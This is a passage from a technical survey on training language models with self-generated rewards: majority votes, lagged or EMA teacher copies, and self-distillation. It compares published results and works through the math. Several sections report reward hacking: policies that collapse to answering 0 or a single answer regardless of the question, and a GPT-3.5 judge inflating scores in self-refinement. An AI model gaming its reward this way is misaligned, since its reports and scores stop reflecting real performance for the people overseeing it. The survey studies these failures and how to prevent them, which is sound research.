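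The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as it did with correct answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with correct answers, which kept improving slowly. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the first pass through the set was complete. Training on MATH also collapsed, but after more than two passes.

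As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the base model suddenly rose. The collapsed policy wrote a stretch of nearly random tokens and then gave almost every problem the same final answer, a strategy that always wins a majority vote. Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent the collapse.

Training on a very small set had a different result. When Shafayat and colleagues applied the method to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy settled on one answer for each problem and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the votes became unanimous, which ends learning, before the policy could find a shortcut that worked for every problem.

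They also tried three ways of avoiding the collapse on DAPO:

- **Stopping early:** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so 1% of DAPO with correct answers, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the votes:** The base model voted on every problem before training, and its votes never changed. The resulting policy did about as well as with live votes, and training was much more stable.
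- **Choosing easier problems:** Training on the easiest third of DAPO didn't collapse in three passes, and accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with correct answers. The votes themselves can identify the easy problems, because samples agree more often on them. This subset was also only a third of the size, which may have helped too.

### Full reward for answering zero

A collapsed policy may retain the ability to solve the problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with majority votes on 1,024 science questions. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, and its answers converged on 0 whatever the question.

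Two examples come from step 846. One question asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a mole fraction of 0.0348. The policy works out the right amount, 68.4 grams, but gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel with a driving torque of $\tau_0$ and a resisting torque of $k$ times its speed. The policy derives the correct result, $\tau_0/k$, but again answers 0. Both responses received the full reward of 1.0 because all the sampled answers agreed.

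The vote counts only final answers, so it can't detect that the reasoning contradicts them. Once every sample's final answer is 0, the vote can't correct the problem either, because all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. The reasoning remained intact, unlike the near-random text in Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed run, but the reward failed in the same way in both.

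Of the other models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, improved without collapsing when trained on majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate at mathematics while its reward increased. Confidence rewards eventually failed in every setting.

### Scores can rise without any training

A model's verdicts can become too generous even when its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators then graded each version using the same criteria, without seeing earlier versions.

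With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Judge and human scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation, while human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the human scores for its later essays improved.

Shared weights alone don't explain this result, because another copy of GPT-3.5 that graded each essay without the conversation stayed close to the human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. When both were given the same history, the gap was larger with three earlier rounds than with one. Pan, He and colleagues suspect that the author and judge come to misread the grading criteria in the same way. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect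 may have changed, but the experiment suggests that a judge should be given an answer without the conversation that produced it.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on votes works surprisingly well, given that votes can reward wrong answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that treating each question separately is misleading because all questions share the same weights. The calculations in the previous section mostly did treat them separately, which meant that a wrong majority could only grow. In training, each step combines the updates for a whole batch of questions, and a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that question. The rest of the batch can therefore easily outweigh a wrong vote.

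Whether the correct updates outweigh the errors from wrong votes depends on how the errors add up. Suppose the correct updates for different questions have a small part in common, such as a push towards careful algebra. That part grows in proportion to the number of questions. Unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number, but errors that share a tendency, such as a preference for long answers, grow as fast as the correct signal.

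To express this precisely, let $B$ be the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong vote. Let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between correct updates for different questions, and $\rho_e$ the same for the errors (zero means that they share no direction). If the errors and the correct updates are equally large for each question, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

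where $R$ is the size of the part of the combined update that points away from the correct direction, relative to the size of the correct update.

For example, suppose 40% of the votes are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. Suppose also that the errors don't change the size of the update along the correct direction. If the errors are unrelated to each other, the update is about 14 degrees off course with a batch of 256 questions and 5 degrees off with a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned with each other as the correct updates are, the larger batch only reduces the angle from 24 to 22 degrees.

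Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Two correct updates from different questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, and the cosine between vote-based and correct updates was almost as high. After the researchers corrected for the noise from sampling different questions, the cosine between vote-based and correct updates was 1 within the margin of error for every model.

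They also corrupted the correct rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Rahman and colleagues tested wrong labels by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to the same question, and their results fit this explanation. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but Llama models got worse once the share reached 50%. Tolerance of wrong labels therefore also depends on the model.

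Training on votes can correct some wrong majorities. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on 134 difficult problems it had not trained on. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on three of the other 68. Sampling chance alone would explain only about a third of the corrections.

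Training with correct answers still worked better than training with votes. On MATH500, single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. This is largely what we would expect from sharpening, in which single samples catch up to a majority that improves much less. Part of the early gain may also come from formatting. In the run with correct answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps.

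The direction measurements are also limited to questions on which the samples included both right and wrong answers, 164 out of 256 for the main model. Including the other questions left the corrected cosine near 1, but in the actual batch, the misdirected part grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the correct update. Votes can therefore add a lot of noise on questions the model never answers correctly.

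### Do these findings conflict with the collapses?

The main experiments with majority votes covered very different amounts of training:

| Vote-trained run | Questions per step | Steps | Passes through the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | 16 | 400–600 at the peak | About half | Gains, then collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B on science | 64 | About 500 before collapse | About 31 | Temporary gains, then collapse |
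| Qwen3-4B-Base | 256 | 26 in total | About a quarter | Gains, no reported collapse |

Wilson and colleagues' result applies to individual updates, and their training run ended after 26 steps. By then the policy had trained on about 6,700 questions, roughly as many as the DAPO run had at its peak, but with far fewer updates. Their larger batches may also have helped errors cancel. They estimate that the correct signal starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 questions per batch, and the DAPO run used 16. Small batches don't necessarily make training fail, since noise can also average out over successive steps.

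Their theory also allows for a collapse to a single answer. A push towards answering 0 affects every question in the same way, so it doesn't cancel across a batch. It could be too weak to notice at first and still grow over hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from different steps were almost unrelated but accumulated slightly faster than random errors would. The run's entropy also rose sharply after step 15, which may be an early sign of the near-random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw, though nobody has tested this.

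The shared bias in Ding's model is one way such a push could dominate. But Ding also finds that if sharpening a model's answers to one question helps sharpen its answers to others, adding questions can stop making collapse more likely. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar mutual benefit between questions, so the outcome may depend on whether the shared bias or this benefit is stronger in a given model.

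I think both results are probably right, but about different stages of training. Wrong votes would mostly cancel early on, and a shared error would become important later. Confirming this would require measuring how aligned the errors are throughout a run that collapses.

Their findings conflict with those of Shafayat and colleagues on one remedy. At step 20, the frozen base model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current policy's, with correct majorities on 33% of questions against 35%. But they delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for the current votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes trained the policy about as well as live ones. This may be because fixed votes provide a weaker signal at each step but allow training to continue for longer.

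### What predicts an early failure?

The model's starting ability seems to matter most. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B by training the base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning. The model then improved with majority votes, but it didn't when the same preparation used only the final solutions. In related work, He and colleagues report that the step at which a model collapses under self-reward predicts how much it can gain from reinforcement learning. A short self-reward run could therefore test whether a model is worth training further.

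Varied answers do not reliably indicate that a model is safe from training failure. In Ding's experiments, models whose initial predictions were more spread out collapsed more. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's reasoning on its training problems was more varied than Qwen's, but Llama learned less that carried over to new problems. The more successful models had more variety among responses whose reasoning supported their answers. That finding relies on another language model's judgement of 128 responses at each stage, so it is suggestive at best.

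Shafayat and colleagues, He and colleagues and Ding all find that training on a small set of questions can prevent collapse or make it less likely. However, Qwen2.5-3B still collapsed after about 31 passes through a set of 1,024 science questions. Wilson and colleagues warn that repeating the same questions may give errors on them time to build up.

A reward that rises very quickly is another warning sign. Rahman and colleagues trained two models separately on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 and improved much more on new problems. During self-reward, researchers can use a few questions with known answers to compare the reward with actual accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' vote-trained run, the gap between the two grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in 26 steps, while in the run with correct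 answers it stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10.

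## How does a lagged copy change the reward?

In the collapses described above, the current policy supplied the votes, so a change in its answers changed the reward at the same training step. A lagged copy delays that feedback. Reinforcement learning systems for video games used a similar copy, called a target network, to compute the values that the current network learned to predict. The target network was updated at intervals. In image recognition, a mean teacher provides targets for unlabeled images, and its weights are a running average of those of the network in training.

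### Two ways to keep a copy behind

Let $\theta_k$ be the policy's weights after training step $k$ and $\phi_k$ the copy's weights. An exponential moving average (EMA) mixes the two at every step:

$$\phi_k = \alpha\,\phi_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_k$$

The number $\alpha$ is the *decay*. With a decay of 0.96, the copy takes in 4% of the policy's weights per step. A periodic refresh copies all the weights every $K$ steps and changes nothing in between:

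$$\phi_k = \begin{cases}\theta_k & \text{if } k \text{ is a multiple of } K\\ \phi_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To find out how old an EMA copy is, we can substitute its formula into itself. The policy's weights from $i$ steps ago turn out to have a share of $(1-\alpha)\alpha^i$, so the average age is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} i\,(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The average age of the weights in an exponential moving average is 24 steps for a decay of 0.96 and 999 steps for a decay of 0.999. If the copy is instead refreshed every 50 steps, its age runs from 0 to 49 steps and averages 24.5.

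An EMA copy with a decay of 0.96 has about the same average age as a copy refreshed every 50 steps. The refreshed copy is identical to the policy right after each refresh, so it briefly acts as a live scorer. The EMA copy stays behind as long as the policy keeps moving in one direction, and about 13% of its average comes from versions of the policy that are 50 or more steps old. Averaging many versions also smooths out the noise of individual updates.

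The formula for average age assumes a long run. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a decay of 0.999 and trains for only 200 steps in some comparisons. At that point, about 82% of the copy's weights still come from the starting model, so the copy is close to frozen. How far a copy lags also depends on how fast the policy changes, so a copy that is 24 steps old can be nearly the same as the current policy or far behind it.

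### The three-answer example with a delay

The earlier example about primes started from probabilities of 0.5 for 11 (wrong), 0.3 for 10 (right) and 0.2 for 9 (wrong), with the answer's log-probability as the reward and the current policy as both scorer and anchor. If the scorer and the anchor can be different models, the best next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y)^{1/\beta}$$

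With $\beta = 1$, this multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results. Every model in the example has the starting probabilities raised to some power, so the exponents add up:

| Scorer | Anchor | Exponent after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 11 (wrong) | 10 (right) | 9 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Current policy | 2, 4, 8 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| One round behind | Current policy | 2, 3, 5 | 0.919 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
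| Frozen | Current policy | 2, 3, 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Frozen | Frozen | 2, 2, 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |

The first round is the same in every row because no older policy exists yet. After that, a live scorer doubles the exponent each round. With a scorer one round behind, each exponent is the sum of the previous two, so in the long run it grows by about 62% per round. With a scorer ten rounds behind, it grows by about 18% per round, which is still exponential. A frozen scorer adds 1 to the exponent each round. The exponent reaches 8 after three rounds with a live scorer, after four with a scorer one round behind, and after seven with a frozen one.

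Lag therefore slows reinforcement but does not correct a wrong answer. The right answer loses probability in every row, and as long as the anchor keeps moving, the probability of the wrong answer eventually approaches 1. Freezing both models stops the process at a point that depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the wrong answer would be close to 1 after the first round and stay there.

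Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A lagged copy adds no independent evidence, because it comes from the same training as the policy.

### Old beliefs and new shortcuts

With majority votes, lag may not even slow the reinforcement. In the example, 11 is the most common answer under both the frozen copy and the current policy, so with many samples a majority vote from either would reward 11, and its probability would rise equally fast.

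The delay matters when the policy's most common answer changes. Suppose the policy has started to drift towards answering 0 to everything, as in the run by Rahman and colleagues. Of its eight answers to the question about primes, five are 0 and three are 11. If the policy's own vote sets the reward, 0 is marked correct. GRPO then gives each 0 an advantage of about +0.77 and each 11 about −1.29, which makes the policy more likely to answer 0. If a copy from before the drift votes instead, it still picks 11, so each 0 gets about −0.77 and each 11 about +1.29.

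The copy's vote for 11 has blocked the new shortcut of answering 0, but it did so by rewarding an old error. This works only while the policy still gives some answer other than 0. If all eight answers are 0, none matches the copy's vote, so the policy can't learn from it. If the copy is updated, it gradually learns the shortcut too.

A lagged copy protects best against errors that appear suddenly during training. It does little against errors that were present at the start, or against a bias that grows so slowly that the copy can acquire it too.

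### What a lagged self-teacher rewards

For a question $x$, a response so far $y_{<t}$ and feedback $z$, a lagged self-teacher's reward for a possible next token $v$ is

$$r_t(v) = \log \pi_{\text{lag}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z) - \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This difference mixes two comparisons, since the self-teacher has both extra information and older weights. Adding and subtracting the lagged copy's log-probability without the feedback separates them:

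$$r_t(v) = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{lag}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}, z)}{\pi_{\text{lag}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{credit from feedback}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{lag}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{pull towards the older policy}}$$

The first term measures how the feedback changes the probability that the copy assigns to the token. The second term remains even if the feedback is blank. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the copy, so it acts as a built-in KL penalty. This penalty has the same weight as the first term, with no separate coefficient to weaken it. With a live self-teacher, the second term is zero.

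Suppose the policy has a 0.6 probability of starting its list of primes with "1", and the lagged copy gives this token a probability of 0.4 without the solution and 0.05 with it. The credit is then about −2.1 and the pull about −0.4. Both make the mistake less likely, and they add up to the −2.5 in the earlier example.

The two terms can also conflict. Suppose the policy has since learned to start with "2" and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the copy gives it 0.5 without the solution and 0.8 with it. The feedback gives the token a credit of +0.47, but the pull is −0.59. Because the copy lags behind the policy, the total is −0.12, and training slightly reduces the probability of the right token.

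*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a live self-teacher, the rewards along a response sum to the *pointwise mutual information* between response and feedback. This is the logarithm of the factor by which the response changes the model's probability of the feedback. If the response raises the probability of "all tests pass" from 0.2 to 0.8, the sum is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The result assumes that the model's predictions with and without feedback come from one consistent joint distribution, which training doesn't guarantee.

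Shen and colleagues note that a lagged copy adds a gap between teacher and policy. This gap is the second term in the split above. Under the same assumption, the credit terms still sum to a pointwise mutual information, but it reflects the older policy's interpretation of the feedback. Errors in that interpretation can therefore affect the credit as well as the pull.

Lag also doesn't stop the copy from rewarding tokens that have little to do with the specific question. In a coding example from the same work, the self-teacher rewarded the word "import" and stock phrases about solving the problem efficiently almost as much as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens make success a little more likely on nearly any coding task. To reduce this, Shen and colleagues also compute each token's log-probability under the copy with an unrelated question in place of the real one, and subtract a tenth of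 that log-probability from the reward. Across coding, science and tool-use tasks, this gave the best overall results on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly by helping where ordinary self-teaching was weak.

### A lagged copy that votes on the labels

The most direct use of a lagged copy is to have it supply the labels in place of an answer key. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called Co-rewarding-II. GRPO with a KL penalty already keeps a reference model in memory as an anchor, and the method also uses this model as the teacher. At each step, the policy and the teacher each generate eight answers to every question. The teacher's majority answer becomes the label, and each policy answer that matches it receives a reward of 1. The method then updates the teacher's weights as an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. This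 requires no additional model in memory, but it doubles the number of answers to generate.

The decay rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the teacher follows the policy fairly closely at first and hardly at all by the end. After 300 steps, roughly the span of the training curves for the larger dataset, the starting model still makes up about 23% of the teacher, and the teacher's weights are on average about 210 steps old.

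Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, an English set of about 14,100 mathematics problems, with labels from different sources. These were the percentages of correct answers on four mathematics tests (the averages are simple means of the four columns):

| Labels from | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 31.2 |
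| Live votes | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 57.9 |
| Frozen copy's votes | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 | 58.5 |
| EMA copy's votes | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 | 61.3 |
| Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 65.0 |

All the label sources produced most of the available improvement. The EMA copy raised the average by 3.4 points over live votes, closing about half of the gap between live votes and correct answers. Self-generated labels beat correct ones on GSM8K, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model probably lost many points there through formatting or failure to stop rather than bad arithmetic. It solved only 28% of these school-level problems, compared with 72% of the harder MATH500 problems.

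The lagged copy's effect is clearer in the accuracy of the labels during training. With live votes, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. In one example, the policy correctly derived 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer, the same shortcut that Rahman and colleagues observed. The frozen copy's labels stayed about as accurate as at the start, while the EMA copy's kept improving.

The three-answer example would predict the frozen copy's flat line, but it can't explain the EMA copy's improvement because it treats each question in isolation. Wilson and colleagues found that training on many questions can correct some wrong majorities. An updated copy picks up these corrections, while a frozen copy misses them.

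The table's figures for live votes probably come from a checkpoint before the fall to almost zero, since a policy that had collapsed that far could hardly solve 78.6% of MATH500. If so, the table compares the methods near their best, and the difference between them at the end of training would be much larger.

A related method, Co-rewarding-I, uses reworded questions instead of a lagged copy. A separate 32-billion-parameter model rephrases every question, and the current policy's majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. A shortcut must then work on both versions, but the current policy still supplies every label. Training with Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, while Co-rewarding-II remained stable on both. Combining the two methods left the four-test average for Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k unchanged at 61.3. Rewording may have offered less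 protection because a policy that answers 0 to everything produces the same majority answer for both versions of a question.

### A less favourable comparison

Other researchers later found a much smaller advantage. In September 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, included Co-rewarding's EMA teacher among the baselines for a new method. They trained four models on DAPO-14k and averaged their accuracy over eight tests, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding:

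| Model | Live votes | EMA copy's votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.4 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.0 | 27.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.5 | 34.9 | 40.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.4 |

The EMA copy beat live votes by at most 0.7 points. Results on a single test typically varied by about that much for either method when the researchers repeated training on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with different random seeds. In four further comparisons on the same model, with other training sets or reinforcement learning algorithms, the lead was 1.1 to 1.5 points.

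The difference is small partly because the researchers tested the checkpoint with the best accuracy on 500 validation problems, which they checked every 20 steps. Choosing checkpoints this way hides the sharp decline that several methods showed after improving. It also uses correct answers to decide when to stop, which removes much of the need for a stable scorer.

The training settings may have contributed too. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a third of Zhang and colleagues' peak learning rate and made a single pass through the problems, so the policy may have changed less and differed less from its lagged copy. They also generated 32 answers per question for every method, half of them only for constructing the labels, which makes a live vote less erratic.

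Their own method reduces the role of chance in a vote. The same answer can win in one group of samples and lose in another, so they recompute each answer's reward over thousands of possible groups from a pool of 32 answers and average the resulting advantages. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average score from 34.5 to 37.1 with live votes and from 34.9 to 38.0 with votes from the EMA teacher. In this setting, reducing noise in the votes helped much more than taking them from the lagged EMA teacher.

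Together, the two studies suggest that a lagged voter mainly prevents or delays collapse. The benefit is small if someone can detect a collapse and return to an earlier checkpoint, but larger if nobody has the labelled problems needed to do that.

### A baseline for a sampled thought

In RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, the lagged copy doesn't judge outputs at all. Hatamizadeh and colleagues train a model on ordinary text by having it write a short chain of reasoning, or thought, before it predicts the next token. The thought $c$ earns a reward if it makes the token that actually follows, $x_t$, more likely:

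$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log p_{\text{lag}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The live policy computes the first term, and an EMA copy computes the second. The copy predicts the token without any thought, which gives the baseline that the prediction with a thought has to improve on. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the current model would move too far from a frozen baseline, while a baseline with no lag would make the reward shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

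However, the published update rule doesn't support this argument. For each piece of text, the policy writes a group of $G$ thoughts. The advantage of each thought is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. The baseline is the same for every thought in the group, so subtracting the average cancels it.

Suppose "ten" follows the text "The number of primes below 30 is". Four thoughts lead the policy to give "ten" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives it 0.25. The rewards are about 0.69, 0.18, −0.22 and −0.92, and the advantages are about 1.01, 0.33, −0.21 and −1.13. If the copy had given "ten" a probability of 0.05, every reward would be 1.61 higher and the advantages would be the same. A live, lagged or frozen baseline would therefore produce the same update.

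The baseline still affects how we read the reward curve. A positive reward is supposed to mean that thinking helped. But when the baseline is an older copy of the model, the reward can also be positive because the current model predicts this kind of text better than the copy did, even without generating a thought.

RLP's results are good, but they aren't evidence for lag. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, RLP raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. After identical further training, the RLP model was still ahead, by 42.5% to 39.9%. The text itself probably stops the policy from inflating its own reward. The next token comes from a document, so a thought that makes the policy confident of the wrong word gets a low reward.

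NOVER, another method from 2025, rewards reasoning according to how likely it makes a given reference answer. It measures this likelihood with a proxy model that it periodically synchronises with the policy. This lagged copy does affect which reasoning scores best, but the reference answer comes from outside the model.

### Old answers as the ones to reject

Lag can also speed up learning from self-generated preferences. In self-rewarding training with DPO, the policy's worst answers improve along with its best ones, and the two become hard to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on Llama3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using a separate language model as the grader. Over four iterations, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its initial size.

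The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this is a problem. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the scaled difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. If the answers are near-paraphrases, the two gradients in the last bracket nearly cancel, and the policy learns very little from the pair.

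Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the answers apart by taking them from different points in training:

1. The current policy and the initial model, a frozen copy from before self-rewarding began, each write seven answers to a prompt.
2. The current policy scores all 14. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
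4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current policy scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the chosen one.
5. DPO on the improved pairs, starting again from the current policy, produces the policy for the next iteration.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the resulting model won 29.4% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model's answers, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. After correction for answer length, the figures were 27.9% and 19.9%. The new method ran for two iterations and ordinary self-rewarding for four, so that both used similar amounts of compute. Most of the gain came from the old answers, since a version without the future model reached 29.1%, or 25.7% after the length correction, although it took four iterations.

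In this method the current policy remains the judge, so its biases determine which answers win. If it overrates padded answers and the initial model wrote shorter ones, the old answers will tend to be rejected, and the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers will teach the policy to pad more. The frozen copy therefore strengthens the push towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when its judgement is wrong, whereas lag weakened the push towards an existing belief in the three-answer example.

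The benefit also varied greatly between models. The raw win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that the method amplifies whatever improvement self-rewarding already produces, and would stop working if self-rewarding produced none.

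## How far behind should the copy stay?

The fullest evidence comes from self-distillation, in which a self-teacher with extra information in its prompt gives the policy a target at every token. Training consistently goes badly when the self-teacher has no lag, but results differ on whether the copy should follow the policy slowly, be updated to match it at intervals or stay fixed.

### How self-distillation works

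Self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO, comes from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It suits tasks where a program checks the answer, especially if the program also returns a message such as a runtime error. One training step works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a question.
2. The program checks each answer and returns any error messages.
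3. For each answer, the method builds a longer prompt for the self-teacher. Besides the question, it can include a correct answer from the same group and the error message from a failed attempt.
4. The policy learns to match the self-teacher's token probabilities along the original answer. The self-teacher writes nothing new, so this step is cheap.

In one example, Qwen3-8B is asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes one that uses `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback but no corrected version in its prompt, the self-teacher's predictions differ from the original code almost only at the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage.

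On 131 contest problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The policy trained on the same 131 problems using half of each problem's tests, and the final evaluation used all the tests.

Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, replaces the feedback with a demonstration, a good answer from an expert or another model. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the policy answer each question once. The self-teacher is given the question, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own words, and the policy learns to match the self-teacher's probabilities at each token of the policy's answer. On a test of choosing the right software call, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one in its prompt.

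Both methods are only partly self-referential. The test results and demonstrations come from outside the model, and the copy determines how they translate into token probabilities.

### Live, frozen and slowly moving teachers

Shenfeld and colleagues tried three versions of the self-teacher. A frozen copy of the base model gave stable training but consistently weaker results, since it doesn't reflect anything the policy has learned. Training diverged when the current policy was its own teacher. They attribute this to small random changes in the token probabilities, which enter the teacher at once, return to the policy in the next target and grow. An EMA copy gave the best results. The update rates they tried, from 0.01 to 0.05, correspond to decays of 0.99 to 0.95 and average ages of 99 to 19 steps.

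Hübotter and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the coding problems, with three random seeds per teacher. These are the best and average accuracies over the first 90 steps, in per cent, with standard errors:

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| EMA, decay 0.99 | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
| Mix of current and initial teacher | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

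The live teacher is clearly the worst, and its runs eventually diverged. The choice among the other three matters much less. The EMA copy's best accuracy beats the frozen copy's by 0.5 points, which is less than the combined standard error of about 0.8. Its 0.9-point lead in average accuracy is more convincing. But after 90 steps, the starting model still made up about 40% of this EMA copy's weights, so the table mostly compares a frozen copy with a nearly frozen one.

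The policy later outperformed the frozen initial self-teacher, which got 42.5% right when it wrote its own solutions with the most useful feedback in its prompt. This is probably because only the teacher's weights are frozen. Its prompt changes with every attempt, and as the policy solves more problems, more of the prompts contain a correct solution.

### A sweep of refresh schedules

The most detailed test of the copy's speed is by Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions with a self-teacher built as in SDPO, and changed only the teacher's schedule. Each step used 16 questions with four answers each. After 100 steps, they measured accuracy on 210 other questions, averaged over 16 answers per question:

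| Teacher's schedule | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Refresh every step | Run stopped at step 16 |
| Every 2 steps | 0.225 |
| Every 3 steps | 0.673 |
| Every 5 steps | 0.653 |
| Every 8 steps | 0.596 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.669 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.629 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.755 |
| Never (frozen) | 0.697 |
| EMA, decay 0.90 | 0.645 |
| EMA, decay 0.96 | 0.713 |

The two fastest schedules failed because response length grew out of control. With a refresh at every step, responses passed 8,000 tokens by step 10. With a refresh every two steps, the average response jumped from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88, then stayed near the limit of 8,192. Guo and colleagues place the collapses at steps 10 and 87, but those steps mark changes in length. They measured accuracy only at the end of the sweep, so nobody knows when it fell.

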